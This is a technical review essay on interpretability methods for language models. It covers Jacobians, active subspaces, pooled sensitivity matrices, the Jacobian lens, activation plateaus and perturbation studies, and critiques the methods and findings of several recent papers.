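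Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested predictions about small pushes to the residual stream. They chose a concept, such as toxicity or irony, and found its direction at each layer from the difference between the average activations for two classes of prompts. They then computed the last token's Jacobian through each layer while holding the earlier tokens fixed, which introduces no error because earlier tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones. They reduced each Jacobian to 32 dimensions, always including the concept's direction, and used these smaller matrices to predict how much a push at each layer would change the concept's final score.

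In GPT-2-large, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects across layers was 0.99 or 1.00 on every task shown. To reach a given change in the score, spreading the push equally over all layers usually took two to five times as much energy (the sum of the squared pushes) as following the schedule computed from the small matrices. Pushing only at the last layer often took about ten times as much as following the schedule.

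The final score is a single number, so at one prompt its gradient gives one direction per layer that predicts the effect of every small enough push. Computing that gradient would make the 32-dimensional model unnecessary. The linear predictions also held for pushes of a practical size, and over a broad range of sizes, which is a more valuable result than the 32 dimensions.

Nettasinghe and Joseph also compared three sizes of GPT-2 and found that the average rank correlation rose with size, from about 0.77 to 0.81 and then 0.995. They present this as a scaling principle. Because they tested only three models, all from one family released in 2019, it is better to treat it as a hypothesis about current models, which are far larger.

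### From one prompt to the next

A Jacobian for one prompt is useful for practical questions about that prompt, such as which token to change or at which layer to intervene. Its errors can also be detected, as the ablations and measured pushes show. But it doesn't predict anything about other prompts. Nettasinghe and Joseph recompute their matrices for each prompt, and the eigenvector that Liu and colleagues keep depends on the next-token probabilities, which change with the prompt.

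Golden acknowledges this limit, writing that a short distance away in the space of embeddings, the detached Jacobian will be "extremely different". He considers this less serious for language models because real inputs use only the embeddings of actual tokens, so there is no obvious need to study the space between them. This is a reasonable defence of using the method to explain one prediction. But the gaps between tokens make the problem worse for a general description of the model, because even the nearest other prompt is some distance away.

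In his illustration, Llama 3.2 3B generates text from the beginning-of-text marker alone. The marker's embedding is the same at every step, but its matrix changes when the model adds "The", and again after the next token. Each matrix is nearly rank one, but a thousand such matrices could have a thousand different dominant directions, just as the gradients of ½‖x‖² point in different directions across inputs.

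Golden proposes computing the matrices for many predictions across a data set and looking for patterns to find out whether they share directions. Computing a full set for an eight-token prompt takes about ten seconds for Llama 3.2 3B on one graphics processor, so a thousand prompts of that length would take less than three hours.

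## Measurements pooled over many prompts

Researchers have to pool Jacobians over many prompts to find out whether different prompts share their important directions. The one published estimate of C suggests that nearly every direction in the residual stream matters, but the evidence is weak. Researchers have studied the mean Jacobian more closely, but it leaves out much of the information in C.

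### An estimate near the maximum

Sarkar and Deka call the effective rank of C at a layer its *causal dimensionality*. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate it at about 1,990, or 86% of the maximum of 2,304. Taken at face value, this means the layer has no small active subspace for general text.

Instead of computing C, they counted *features*, the directions in the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. The estimate takes five steps.

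1. Take seven autoencoders for the same layer, with dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 features.
2. Score every feature by multiplying its activation by the slope of a measure of change in the model's predictions, and average the absolute value over 200 passages. The score approximates how much the predictions would change without the feature.
3. For the smallest dictionary, set a threshold that the top 2% of features pass.
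4. Keep this threshold and count the features that pass it in each larger dictionary.
5. Fit a curve that levels off, κ(1 − e^(−m/τ)), where m is the size of the dictionary, and take its ceiling κ as the estimate.

The idea is that the count should stop growing once the dictionary is large enough to contain every direction that affects the output. The scores seem sound. In a sample of 1,000 features, the rank correlation between a feature's score and the measured effect of changing it was 0.838 overall and above 0.95 among the top 5%.

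The curve is the weak part. The last column below follows from the published values of κ and τ.

| Features in the dictionary | Features above the threshold | Fitted curve (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 37 |
| 32,768 | 240 | 73 |
| 65,536 | 171 | 140 |
| 131,072 | 532 | 280 |
| 262,144 | 488 | 510 |
| 524,288 | 763 | 890 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 1,380 |

Sarkar and Deka fitted a curve with two free parameters to only the last four rows. They attribute the early fall to features that split one direction between them, so that each part drops below the threshold. The count rises by 87% between the two largest dictionaries and shows no sign of levelling off, so the ceiling comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

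Their bootstrap interval for κ runs from 545 to 5,130. The lower end is below the 1,427 features they had already counted, and the upper end is more than twice the number of dimensions, 2,304. They describe their estimate of 1,990 as an order-of-magnitude figure but call its ratio to the number of dimensions, 0.86, robust because a second type of curve gives 0.77. The ratio is just as uncertain as the estimate, since it is the estimate divided by a fixed number, and its interval runs from 0.24 to 2.2.

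### Features are not dimensions

The number of features can exceed the number of dimensions, because many features can point in nearly the same direction. In another set of autoencoders for this layer, the count reached 28,801. Sarkar and Deka consider that set confounded because the number of features active at once varied with the size of the dictionary, so they base their estimate on a set in which this number is constant. The counts in that set are lower, but the effective rank of C does not limit them.

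One of their controls shows how much the count depends on the autoencoder. They replaced the smallest autoencoder's encoder, which computes the features' activations, with a random matrix. The number of features above the threshold rose from 328 to 3,040, even though the language model, and therefore C, stayed the same.

They also sketch a proof that, as the dictionary grows, the count converges to the number of eigenvalues of C above some threshold. The sketch assumes that each important direction ends up with one feature, but doesn't rule out that it ends up with several. They add that the number of eigenvalues above the threshold is at most the effective rank, which isn't true in general. If the eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, all three exceed it, but the effective rank is about 1.9.

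Sarkar and Deka built a synthetic 64-dimensional model and knew which 50 of its 500 features affected the output. They trained autoencoders on it 24 times and recovered none of the 50 directions, even when a cosine similarity of 0.3 counted as a match. They conclude that the method doesn't recover a basis for the directions that matter. Even a correct count from this method would therefore not provide an active subspace.

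Their participation ratio of about 280 is more robust in one respect, because it needs no threshold or curve and is nearly the same for every dictionary. The scores are about as concentrated as they would be if 280 features shared the total equally. But the ratio isn't computed from the eigenvalues of C, so we can't compare it with 1,990 to find out how long the eigenvalues' tail is.

### Results built into the threshold

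When Sarkar and Deka compared Gemma-2-2B with the larger Gemma-2-9B, they set a new threshold for each model at the top 2% of 16,384 values, so the count had to be 328 for both. An untrained network would have given 328 as well. They acknowledge this, yet the paper's summary still presents the match as evidence that causal dimensionality doesn't grow with model size. The count is constant across eight layers for the same reason.

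About 98% of the features that ever fire are "inert" in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but this result follows mostly from how the threshold is set. The threshold is chosen so that 2% of all features pass it, and nearly all the features in these autoencoders fire at some point.

Other results could have come out differently. Applying the 9B model's threshold to the 2B model's scores selects 336 features instead of 328, so the upper ends of the two sets of scores are similar. Within Gemma-2-2B, the score needed to reach the top 2% falls by a factor of 20 between layer 1 and layer 23.

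The main result about growth is also a real measurement, since the threshold stayed fixed as the dictionaries grew. With a dictionary 64 times larger, the number of features that fire grew by a factor of 15.6, and the number above the threshold by only 4.35. But with a threshold ten times lower, the number above it grew by a factor of 21.4, which reverses the finding. Sarkar and Deka had predicted in advance that this growth factor would be below 10 at four of five thresholds. It was below 10 at three, and they report the test as failed. An appendix describes a second check in which the growth factor stays between 4.0 and 4.7 even at a quarter of the original threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the main text, which gives 12.3 at 0.3 times the original threshold.

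A direct measurement looks feasible. Sarkar and Deka judged exact Jacobians too computationally demanding at scale, but Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last for the same model, using short texts. Multiplying these by the derivative of the final normalisation and by the output matrix would give Jacobians from the middle layer to the logits.

C can also be estimated with less computation. For a vector u of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one for each logit, a single backward pass gives Jᵀu, and the average of (Jᵀu)(Jᵀu)ᵀ over many such vectors is JᵀJ. One pass per passage therefore gives an unbiased estimate of C, although estimating a spectrum with two thousand sizeable eigenvalues would probably take tens of thousands of passes.

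### From seven directions to two thousand

Even if 1,990 is roughly right, it could be compatible with the counts of about seven from the studies of Jacobian products. Suppose there are 300 equally common kinds of prompt, and at each prompt the output responds equally to seven perpendicular directions and to nothing else. The pooled result then depends on how many of the seven directions all the kinds share.

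| Directions shared by all 300 kinds | Dimensions spanned | Effective rank of C | Participation ratio of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Five of seven | 605 | about 36 | about 9.8 |
| None | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,100 |

In the middle row, five eigenvalues are 300 times larger than the other 600, so a researcher would see a clear gap after the fifth. In the last row, the network is simple at every prompt but has no small active subspace. Pooling therefore measures how much the prompts have in common.

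These numbers show only that both findings could be true. The actual studies used different models, layers and outputs, and the seven probably came from averaged Jacobians rather than from single prompts.

Pooling can raise the effective rank of C to at most the number of Jacobians in the average times their typical effective rank (a geometric mean, weighted by the size of each Jacobian). With one Jacobian from each of 200 passages and a typical effective rank of seven, the pooled effective rank could not exceed 1,400. A pooled effective rank of 1,990 would require a typical effective rank of about ten.

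### Effects that cancel

Most other pooled measurements use the mean Jacobian, E[J], instead of C. Suppose a function has gradient v on half the prompts and −v on the other half. The mean gradient is zero, as it was for x². But (−v)(−v)ᵀ equals vvᵀ, so C = vvᵀ, and v spans the active subspace. In a language model, v might represent that a statement is true. Moving along v could favour the answer "yes" when a prompt asks whether the statement is true, and "no" when it asks whether it is false.

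For any Jacobian,

C = E[J]ᵀE[J] + E[(J − E[J])ᵀ(J − E[J])].

The first term comes from the average response, and the second comes from the variation around it. The mean Jacobian determines only the first term. In the example with v and −v, the first term is zero, so C equals the second.

Averaging can also raise the effective rank, as it did for diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), and the rise can be extreme. Ostrow and colleagues construct matrices that all have the singular values e^(−β), e^(−2β) and so on, but assign these values to a fixed set of directions in a different random order for each matrix. With β = 1, each matrix has an effective rank of about 1.6, however many directions there are. In the mean of many such matrices, every direction has nearly the same singular value, so the effective rank approaches the full dimension. The same happens to C, so a flat pooled spectrum can come from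 matrices whose individual spectra are very steep.

### The Jacobian lens

The best-known use of a mean Jacobian is the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. They wanted to learn which words an activation in the middle of the network makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later, so their average includes effects on the last layer at the same position and all later positions. Multiplying an activation by the mean Jacobian and then applying the model's usual final steps gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are a readable summary of the activation.

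An older method, the logit lens, applies the final steps directly to the activation, as if the mean Jacobian were the identity matrix. This works fairly well in late layers and worse in earlier ones.

For each token in the vocabulary, the mean Jacobian also gives the direction in the residual stream that raises that token's score the most. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 of these directions are active above chance at a typical position in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They define the *J-space* as the set of all sums of a few of these directions with positive weights.

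The J-space differs from an active subspace in that its token directions together span most of the residual stream from about a third of the way through the network. They can span all of it because there are more tokens than dimensions. The J-space looks small at any one position only because few of its directions are active there, as in the illustration with 300 kinds of prompt.

These directions also explain little of the variance of the activations, so principal component analysis could easily miss them. A typical position's set of active directions accounts for at most 10% of the variance, after subtracting what random directions would explain. Yet later parts of the network respond strongly to these directions. In the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplifies a token direction up to about ten times as much as a random one.

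### Swapping and removing the lens directions

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along pairs of them. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. Swapping the components along "spider" and "ant" changed the answer to 6. On 50 similar prompts, swaps like this produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

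They also tested whether any representation of the spider would work as well. Without using the lens, they found a direction for each hidden concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split this direction into a part in the J-space, typically 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part gave the intended answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space in later layers.

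They also removed the J-space contents more broadly, deleting the activation's components along the ten most active token directions at every position in a band of layers. They kept the directions for any of the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell to nearly zero. On ordinary text, the model's predictions changed far less at most positions.

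Results on fourteen tasks split in a similar way. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a given passage were almost unaffected. Performance on translation, summarisation, analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps.

The same information can also matter for one task and not for another. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", Sonnet 4.5 said that a Spanish passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

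An active subspace computed from ordinary text could therefore miss the directions used in two-step reasoning, much as the AGOP missed the rarely used inputs in the example by Boix-Adsera and colleagues. It would then look accurate on routine passages but fail on passages that require such reasoning.

### Which directions survive the average

Ostrow and colleagues compared individual Jacobians with their mean in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They used 96 texts from 16 sources, including Wikipedia in six languages, computer code, poems and recipes, and computed the Jacobian at eight positions in each text. In all four models, the mean differed from the individual Jacobians in both its pattern of singular values and its leading directions.

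Their theory predicts that the lens's leading directions will have effects that are large, steady across later tokens and similar across contexts. This is partly true by definition, because the first direction maximises the product of these three factors. To test whether it holds more generally, they built the lens from Wikipedia articles and measured each factor on other kinds of text, such as news and contracts. The leading directions scored highest on all three factors, and scores declined steadily down the ranking. Directions found by other methods showed this pattern much less clearly.

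The first factor, the average length of the response, is the closest of the three to what C measures. The lens had less of an advantage on this factor. The principal components of the activations also had large effects, and in Qwen3-14B they matched the lens directions from the sixth onward.

Ostrow and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task in which responses can cancel when averaged. A hidden state takes one of two values, and a token shows either the true value or its opposite, depending on a key in the previous token. If both cases are equally common, an ideal predictor's responses cancel exactly when averaged, even though it always uses the hidden state. In the trained transformers, the cancellation was far from complete, which suggests that they handled the two cases partly in the same way. Mean Jacobians may therefore lose less information in trained transformers than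 in the worst case, but a two-layer network on an artificial task is limited evidence.

The singular values of a mean Jacobian don't determine how much the activations vary, so the low share of variance in the Anthropic results needs no special explanation. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with an example that has two directions. The response along the first is always the same, while the response along the second changes sign from context to context and cancels in the mean. If activations vary 99 times as much along the second direction, the first explains 1% of the variance. Swapping the two variances raises this to 99% without changing the Jacobians. C gives both directions the same eigenvalue in either case.

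### Is the mean Jacobian the best linear summary?

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a different account of why the lens works. They show that if activations were Gaussian, the mean Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear fit from the activation to the average later output. Integration by parts gives

E[J] = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ],

where h is the activation, f(h) is the output and s(h) is the gradient of the logarithm of the density. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and the right-hand side becomes Cov(f, h)Σ⁻¹, the least-squares slope.

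The equality fails for other distributions. For f(h) = h³ with h spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean slope is 1 and the least-squares slope is 0.6. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian. Yan and colleagues include an error term for non-Gaussian activations and report that it shrinks towards the end of Qwen3-8B. But their formula for the total error sums the squared entries of the difference between the two slopes without weighting them by Σ, so it mixes quantities in different units.

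Even where the equality holds, the best linear fit can be a poor summary. For ½‖x‖² with standard Gaussian inputs, both slopes are zero, so the linear fit captures none of the function's variation.

For each pair of positions in a text, Yan and colleagues also summed the squared entries of the Jacobian from the earlier position to the later one, which gives the pair's contribution to the sum of the eigenvalues of C. A small minority of pairs contributed most of the total. These were mainly pairs of nearby positions and pairs that included one of a few special positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. A lens built from only the top 10–20% of positions was better at revealing the correct intermediate concepts.

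A pooled C would have the same imbalance because it squares the slopes. If 5% of the pairs have Jacobians ten times larger than the rest, they contribute 84% of the sum of the eigenvalues. A count of directions might then mostly reflect a few unusual positions, so a study should report how its result changes when those positions are removed.

### Attempts to reproduce the lens

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The test was how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. This is a questionable standard for the Jacobian lens, which also averages over later positions and is meant to show intermediate concepts. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting each of the next five tokens, where it should have had an advantage.

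The author, a self-described beginner, checked the code against numerical derivatives and repeated the test with five times as many texts. The result is weak evidence about large models, because GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. Several of the Anthropic experiments do reproduce on Qwen 3.6 27B, a far larger open model.

Two details of the failed replication matter for any pooled measurement. Leaving the first 32 tokens of each text out of the average improved the lens's typical ranking in the early layers about twentyfold, which supports the finding that a few positions can dominate the average. In another variant, the author kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, and the Jacobian lens then came out ahead at 7 of 11 layers, but it was predicting commas, spaces and other common tokens whatever the prompt. The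 remaining entries came from two coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream that are known for extreme values. The largest entries of a pooled matrix can therefore reflect the scale of a few coordinates rather than anything about the text.

### Random vectors in place of gradients

A low pooled count can also be an artefact of a small sample. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) ran a control for this in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*. They computed the counterpart of C for the gradients of a task's loss with respect to a network's weights, then replaced every gradient with a random Gaussian vector of the same length and repeated the calculation.

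In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the real gradients and the random vectors had almost the same rank, so the low rank was not evidence of structure in the model. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the gradients for the feed-forward weights alone had a clearly lower measured rank than the random vectors. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko attribute the ambiguity to having only a few dozen batches of data in a space with very many dimensions.

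Equal lengths matter because unequal lengths lower the count on their own. Thirty perpendicular vectors of equal length have an effective rank of 30. If one of them is ten times longer than the others, it accounts for 78% of the eigenvalue total, and the effective rank drops to 3.6 even though the vectors are still perpendicular.

This experiment concerns weights rather than inputs, but its lesson also applies to active subspaces. Both estimates are averages of N rank-one matrices, and random vectors in a very large space are nearly perpendicular whatever their coordinates represent. The lesson applies most strongly to a scalar output and a whole prompt of embeddings, and less strongly to full Jacobians in a residual stream.

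Their experiments on smaller networks also show how one could measure how much different kinds of input share directions. In a transformer with about 500,000 parameters, the gradients for each of four tasks had an effective rank between 2 and 8. The overlap between the leading subspaces of different tasks averaged 0.11, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.00006 for random subspaces. The tasks therefore shared far more than chance would predict, but each still had mostly its own directions.

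A similar control would work for Jacobians from different prompts. One would keep the singular values of each Jacobian, replace its input directions with random ones, and recompute the effective rank of C. If the effective rank with the real directions were far below the rank with random ones, the prompts would share directions, as in the first two rows of the table for 300 kinds of prompt. If the two ranks were about equal, there would be no sign of shared directions, even if each prompt had only a few. The controls that Sarkar and Deka ran change the autoencoder or the threshold, so they don't test whether prompts share directions.

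## Perturbation studies: discrete tokens and abrupt changes in output

Gradients describe the effect of very small changes in the input, even when they are averaged over many prompts. Editing a prompt is a large change because it replaces whole tokens, and the answer may stay the same or change completely. If much of a language model's behaviour comes from such abrupt changes, even an exact sensitivity matrix could pick out the wrong directions. Perturbation studies, which change the input and measure the output, give some idea of how serious this problem is.

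### Four sources of abrupt change

Language models give rise to both discontinuous and steep functions. A discontinuous function jumps from one value to another, whereas a steep one changes quickly but passes through the values in between, so it still has a gradient.

| Source | What happens | Discontinuous or steep? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens are discrete | No prompt lies between one that contains "very" and one that contains "in" | Neither, since real prompts allow no small steps; as a function of the embeddings, the logits are smooth |
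| Activations lie on plateaus | The output barely changes, then changes quickly | Steep |
| The model picks the top-scoring token | The choice reverses when two logits cross | Discontinuous |
| Every token becomes input for the next | One changed token can alter all the later text | Discontinuous if the model always picks the top token; if it samples, the probability of each text is smooth but can be steep |

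Suppose two tokens have logits of 5.001 and 5.000, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Lowering the first logit by 0.002 reverses the choice, although each token's probability changes by only 0.05 percentage points. The chance of at least one reversal grows with the length of the answer. If a small edit to the prompt has a 0.1% chance of reversing the choice at each position, the text will have diverged in 63% of cases after 1,000 tokens.

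When the model samples its tokens, the probability of a particular text is a product of one factor per token, each a smooth function of the prompt's embeddings. The product can still change very steeply. If each of 1,000 factors falls by 1%, the probability of the whole text falls by more than 99.99%.

### A step that the gradient misses

A small example shows what a jump does to the sensitivity matrix:

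f(x₁, x₂) = step(x₁) + 0.1x₂, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1.

The step is 0 for negative x₁ and 1 for positive x₁. Its variance is 0.25, while that of 0.1x₂ is about 0.0033, so x₁ accounts for about 99% of the variance of f. But the gradient is (0, 0.1) everywhere except at x₁ = 0, which a random sample never hits. C therefore has an eigenvalue of 0.01 for x₂ and 0 for x₁, and the active subspace contains only x₂. The error bound does not apply, because it assumes that f is absolutely continuous.

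We can make the function smooth by replacing the step with a sigmoid of width ε, s = 1/(1 + e^(−x₁/ε)). Its slope is s(1 − s)/ε. The eigenvalue for x₁ is approximately the mean square of this slope:

½ ∫ s²(1 − s)²/ε² dx₁ ≈ (1/2ε) ∫₀¹ s(1 − s) ds = 1/(12ε).

With ε = 0.0001, the eigenvalue for x₁ is about 833, so x₁ now ranks far above x₂. The function has hardly changed, and x₁ still causes about 99% of the variance. Halving ε would double the eigenvalue but barely change the variance, so the eigenvalue mostly reflects how sharp the step is.

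A modest sample can easily miss the thin band in which the sigmoid rises. When ε = 0.0001, about 84% of samples of 200 random inputs contain no input close enough to the band to rank x₁ first. If one input lands in the middle of the band, where the slope is 2,500, the estimated eigenvalue is about 31,000 instead of 833. Constantine and colleagues warned in their original paper that gradient samples may not reveal the true directions when a function varies only in a small part of its domain, and gave a step function in high dimensions as an extreme case.

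Engineers who lack gradients often fit a smooth surrogate to the outputs and differentiate that. The surrogate detects the jump, but the result depends on the sample size. Wycoff (2023), in *Surrogate Active Subspaces for Jump-Discontinuous Functions*, tested this on the sum of a step of height 1 in x₁ and a smooth quadratic term, 6(x₂ − 0.5)², with both inputs between 0 and 1. The step accounts for 56% of the variance and the quadratic term for 44%. With 30 or fewer random points, x₂ ranked above x₁ in the surrogate's sensitivity matrix. With 40 or more, x₁ ranked first. As the points get closer together, the surrogate becomes steeper at the step, so the value for x₁ keeps growing while the value for x₂ levels off. Wycoff also defines an extension of C to functions with jumps and proves that it does not depend on their smooth part.

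### Plateaus in the residual stream

Inside a language model, the closest analogue to this step is the edge of a plateau. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded activations A and B from two prompts, at the last token after the first layer. They then replaced A with A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final residual stream moved from its original value. They used Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

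When the prompts called for different continuations, the output barely changed at first, changed abruptly somewhere in the middle, and then barely changed again. One such pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". For similar prompts, such as two that differed only in "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains *stable regions*, where the output changes little, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

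When the test was repeated on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, the jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while the outputs of networks with random weights changed almost linearly. Training therefore creates the plateaus, although the function remains smooth in exact arithmetic. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions also jumped in the middle, so the final softmax can't be the cause.

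This is in one way worse for a sensitivity matrix than the smoothed step. With the smoothed step, a large enough random sample will include inputs from the thin band where the sigmoid rises, but the activations of real prompts lie on the plateaus, so more prompts may only add gradients from flat areas. Those gradients can still point in the right direction, just as the slope in the flat tail of a sigmoid still points along x₁. But C squares the slopes, so the flattest plateaus get the least weight, even if the output is very different on the other side of the edge.

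Later studies confirmed the plateaus in newer models. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced them mainly to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated activations while keeping their length fixed and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed. Natural activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B lay in "basins" where the output changed slowly, with barriers between the basins where it changed quickly.

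Unlike natural activations, two artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance generally shared one basin, with no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A Gaussian fitted to the activations is therefore a poor substitute for real ones, which matters because the most convenient versions of the active subspace theorem assume Gaussian inputs.

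The basins also correspond to differences in behaviour. Moving a single activation of Llama 3 8B Instruct into a "refusal" basin at the first token of its reply made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. In another test, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese by adding a fixed vector, either at one tuned strength or at a strength chosen for each activation so that it landed in the next basin. On 10,000 tokens of web text, the top token was Chinese 74.8% of the time with the tuned strength and 77.9% with the strength chosen for each activation. This small gain supports the view that the position of the basin edges matters as well as the steering direction.

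### How badly does a quadratic form fit?

At a single prompt, a sensitivity matrix predicts that the squared response to a small step v is vᵀCv, which is a quadratic form. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a formula of this type also describes the edge of a plateau. They rotated early activations towards one direction, towards another and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the network passed a threshold. They then fitted an exponent p to the shape of the edge:

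|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ = 1,

where a and b are the components of the push along the two directions, each divided by the push that reaches the edge along that direction alone. A quadratic form gives p = 2, an ellipse. With a larger p, a mixture needs a longer push than either direction alone.

In Gemma-2-9B, 318 pairs of directions for concepts such as gender, wealth and natural languages had a median exponent of 2.30. Random directions had a median of 2.02, and principal components of the activations 1.97. The exponent for the concept directions was also above 2 in five other models. (Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their findings, so it is notable that the later study found plateaus there.)

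Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that if a model has more features than dimensions, no quadratic form can describe it as more sensitive to every feature than to mixtures of features. They are right, and no choice of eigenvectors would fix this. But the departure they measured is modest. With their measured exponent of p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions needs a perturbation about 5% longer than an ellipse would predict. If the same formula held for an equal mixture of 100 directions, the perturbation would need to be 35% longer. They expect the true exponent to be higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for moderately misaligned directions.

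The sudden change at the edge is therefore probably a bigger problem for an active subspace than the edge's shape. Even if the edge were a perfect ellipse, we could not use the slope at the centre to work out how far away it is.

### Rounding errors are a separate problem

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so at a fine enough scale any program computes a step function rather than a smooth one. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are about 10⁻⁹ apart. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied these steps in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the prompt "The capital of France is", they searched for the largest change to the embedding that left the model's final vector bit-for-bit identical.

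They did this along all 4,096 singular vectors of the Jacobian. If the harmless change depended on the slope, it would be about 20 times smaller along the first singular vector than along the fiftieth, since their singular values are 615.3 and 31.1. Instead, it was about 10⁻¹⁰ along all of them, including those with singular values close to zero. At this scale, rounding determines whether the output changes, and the Jacobian is almost irrelevant.

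Islam and colleagues moved an embedding in tiny steps and divided each change in the final vector by the size of the step. The median ratio was zero, because most steps changed nothing, while the mean was in the millions. Yet the largest total movement they report in the final vector is about 0.015, which rarely affects the answer unless two tokens are nearly tied. They then built a near-tie and varied the embedding over a grid with a spacing of 10⁻¹⁰. The top token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points, and the pattern looked like random speckle.

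With a larger step of 0.1, the response broadly followed the order of the singular values, which supports the classical theory of conditioning. They describe their results as contradicting that theory, but it concerns the exact function. The staircase was coarser in 16-bit arithmetic and finer in 64-bit, as one would expect of rounding.

Replacing one word with another moves an embedding by far more than 10⁻¹⁰, so these results are weak evidence about how the output responds to changes of meaning. They do matter for measurement, because a researcher who estimates a slope by taking a tiny step and dividing the change in output by the step's size will mostly measure rounding error. For the first singular vector, one such estimate was above 900 instead of 615. Averaging over ten passes with small random noise brought it to about 600, where it stayed with more passes.

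### Small edits to real prompts

Edits to the text are the most realistic perturbations, but the hardest to relate to a gradient. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 edited versions of 100 school mathematics problems and gave them to four models from 2024 and 2025. Most of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. The scores below are the share of correct answers, with more weight on edits that changed more of the text, except in the first row, which is a plain average.

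| Edit | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Spelling errors and other noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 |
| New layout | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.561 |

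The two stronger models tolerated heavy rewording, noise and padding. Unlike those edits, conflicting instructions, such as an added order to ignore part of the problem, brought every model below 80% of its normal accuracy at some level of severity. So the amount of text changed is a poor predictor of how much the answer changes, at least for good models. Predicting an edit's effect would require knowing which differences in meaning the model responds to, and an active subspace might in principle identify them.

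These results don't show whether one would, because Golsefid measured no gradients and an average over 100 problems can fall gradually even if each answer flips suddenly. The study also found cases where the output changed too little. When an edit gave a problem an impossible premise, three of the four models flagged it in only 7–8% of cases and otherwise calculated an answer as usual.

### A theorem in favour of continuity

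A continuity theorem gives a general reason to expect small edits to a prompt to have little effect on a language model's output. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove that for a large class of transformers and any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 with the following property. If two prompts have the same length and the same last token, and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, no next-token probability differs by more than ε. The same δ works for prompts of every length.

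The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. It also requires the vectors that encode tokens and their positions to stay bounded, which holds for the popular rotary encoding. The proof relies mainly on the fact that attention takes a weighted average over the tokens. When every weight lies between a positive lower limit and a finite upper limit, a few changed tokens in a long prompt can shift the average only slightly. The difficult part of the proof deals with the earliest positions, where the average covers few tokens and one change can shift it a lot. Pasten and colleagues show that these positions make up too small a share of a long prompt to matter much at the end.

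They tested the theorem on a prompt that contained an instruction to continue the sequence with zeros and ones, followed by 190 zeros. They made 100 random variants for each share of changed digits. Changing one digit did not alter the next token in any model, and changing nine altered it in only a few models. Changes near the end of the sequence had the most effect.

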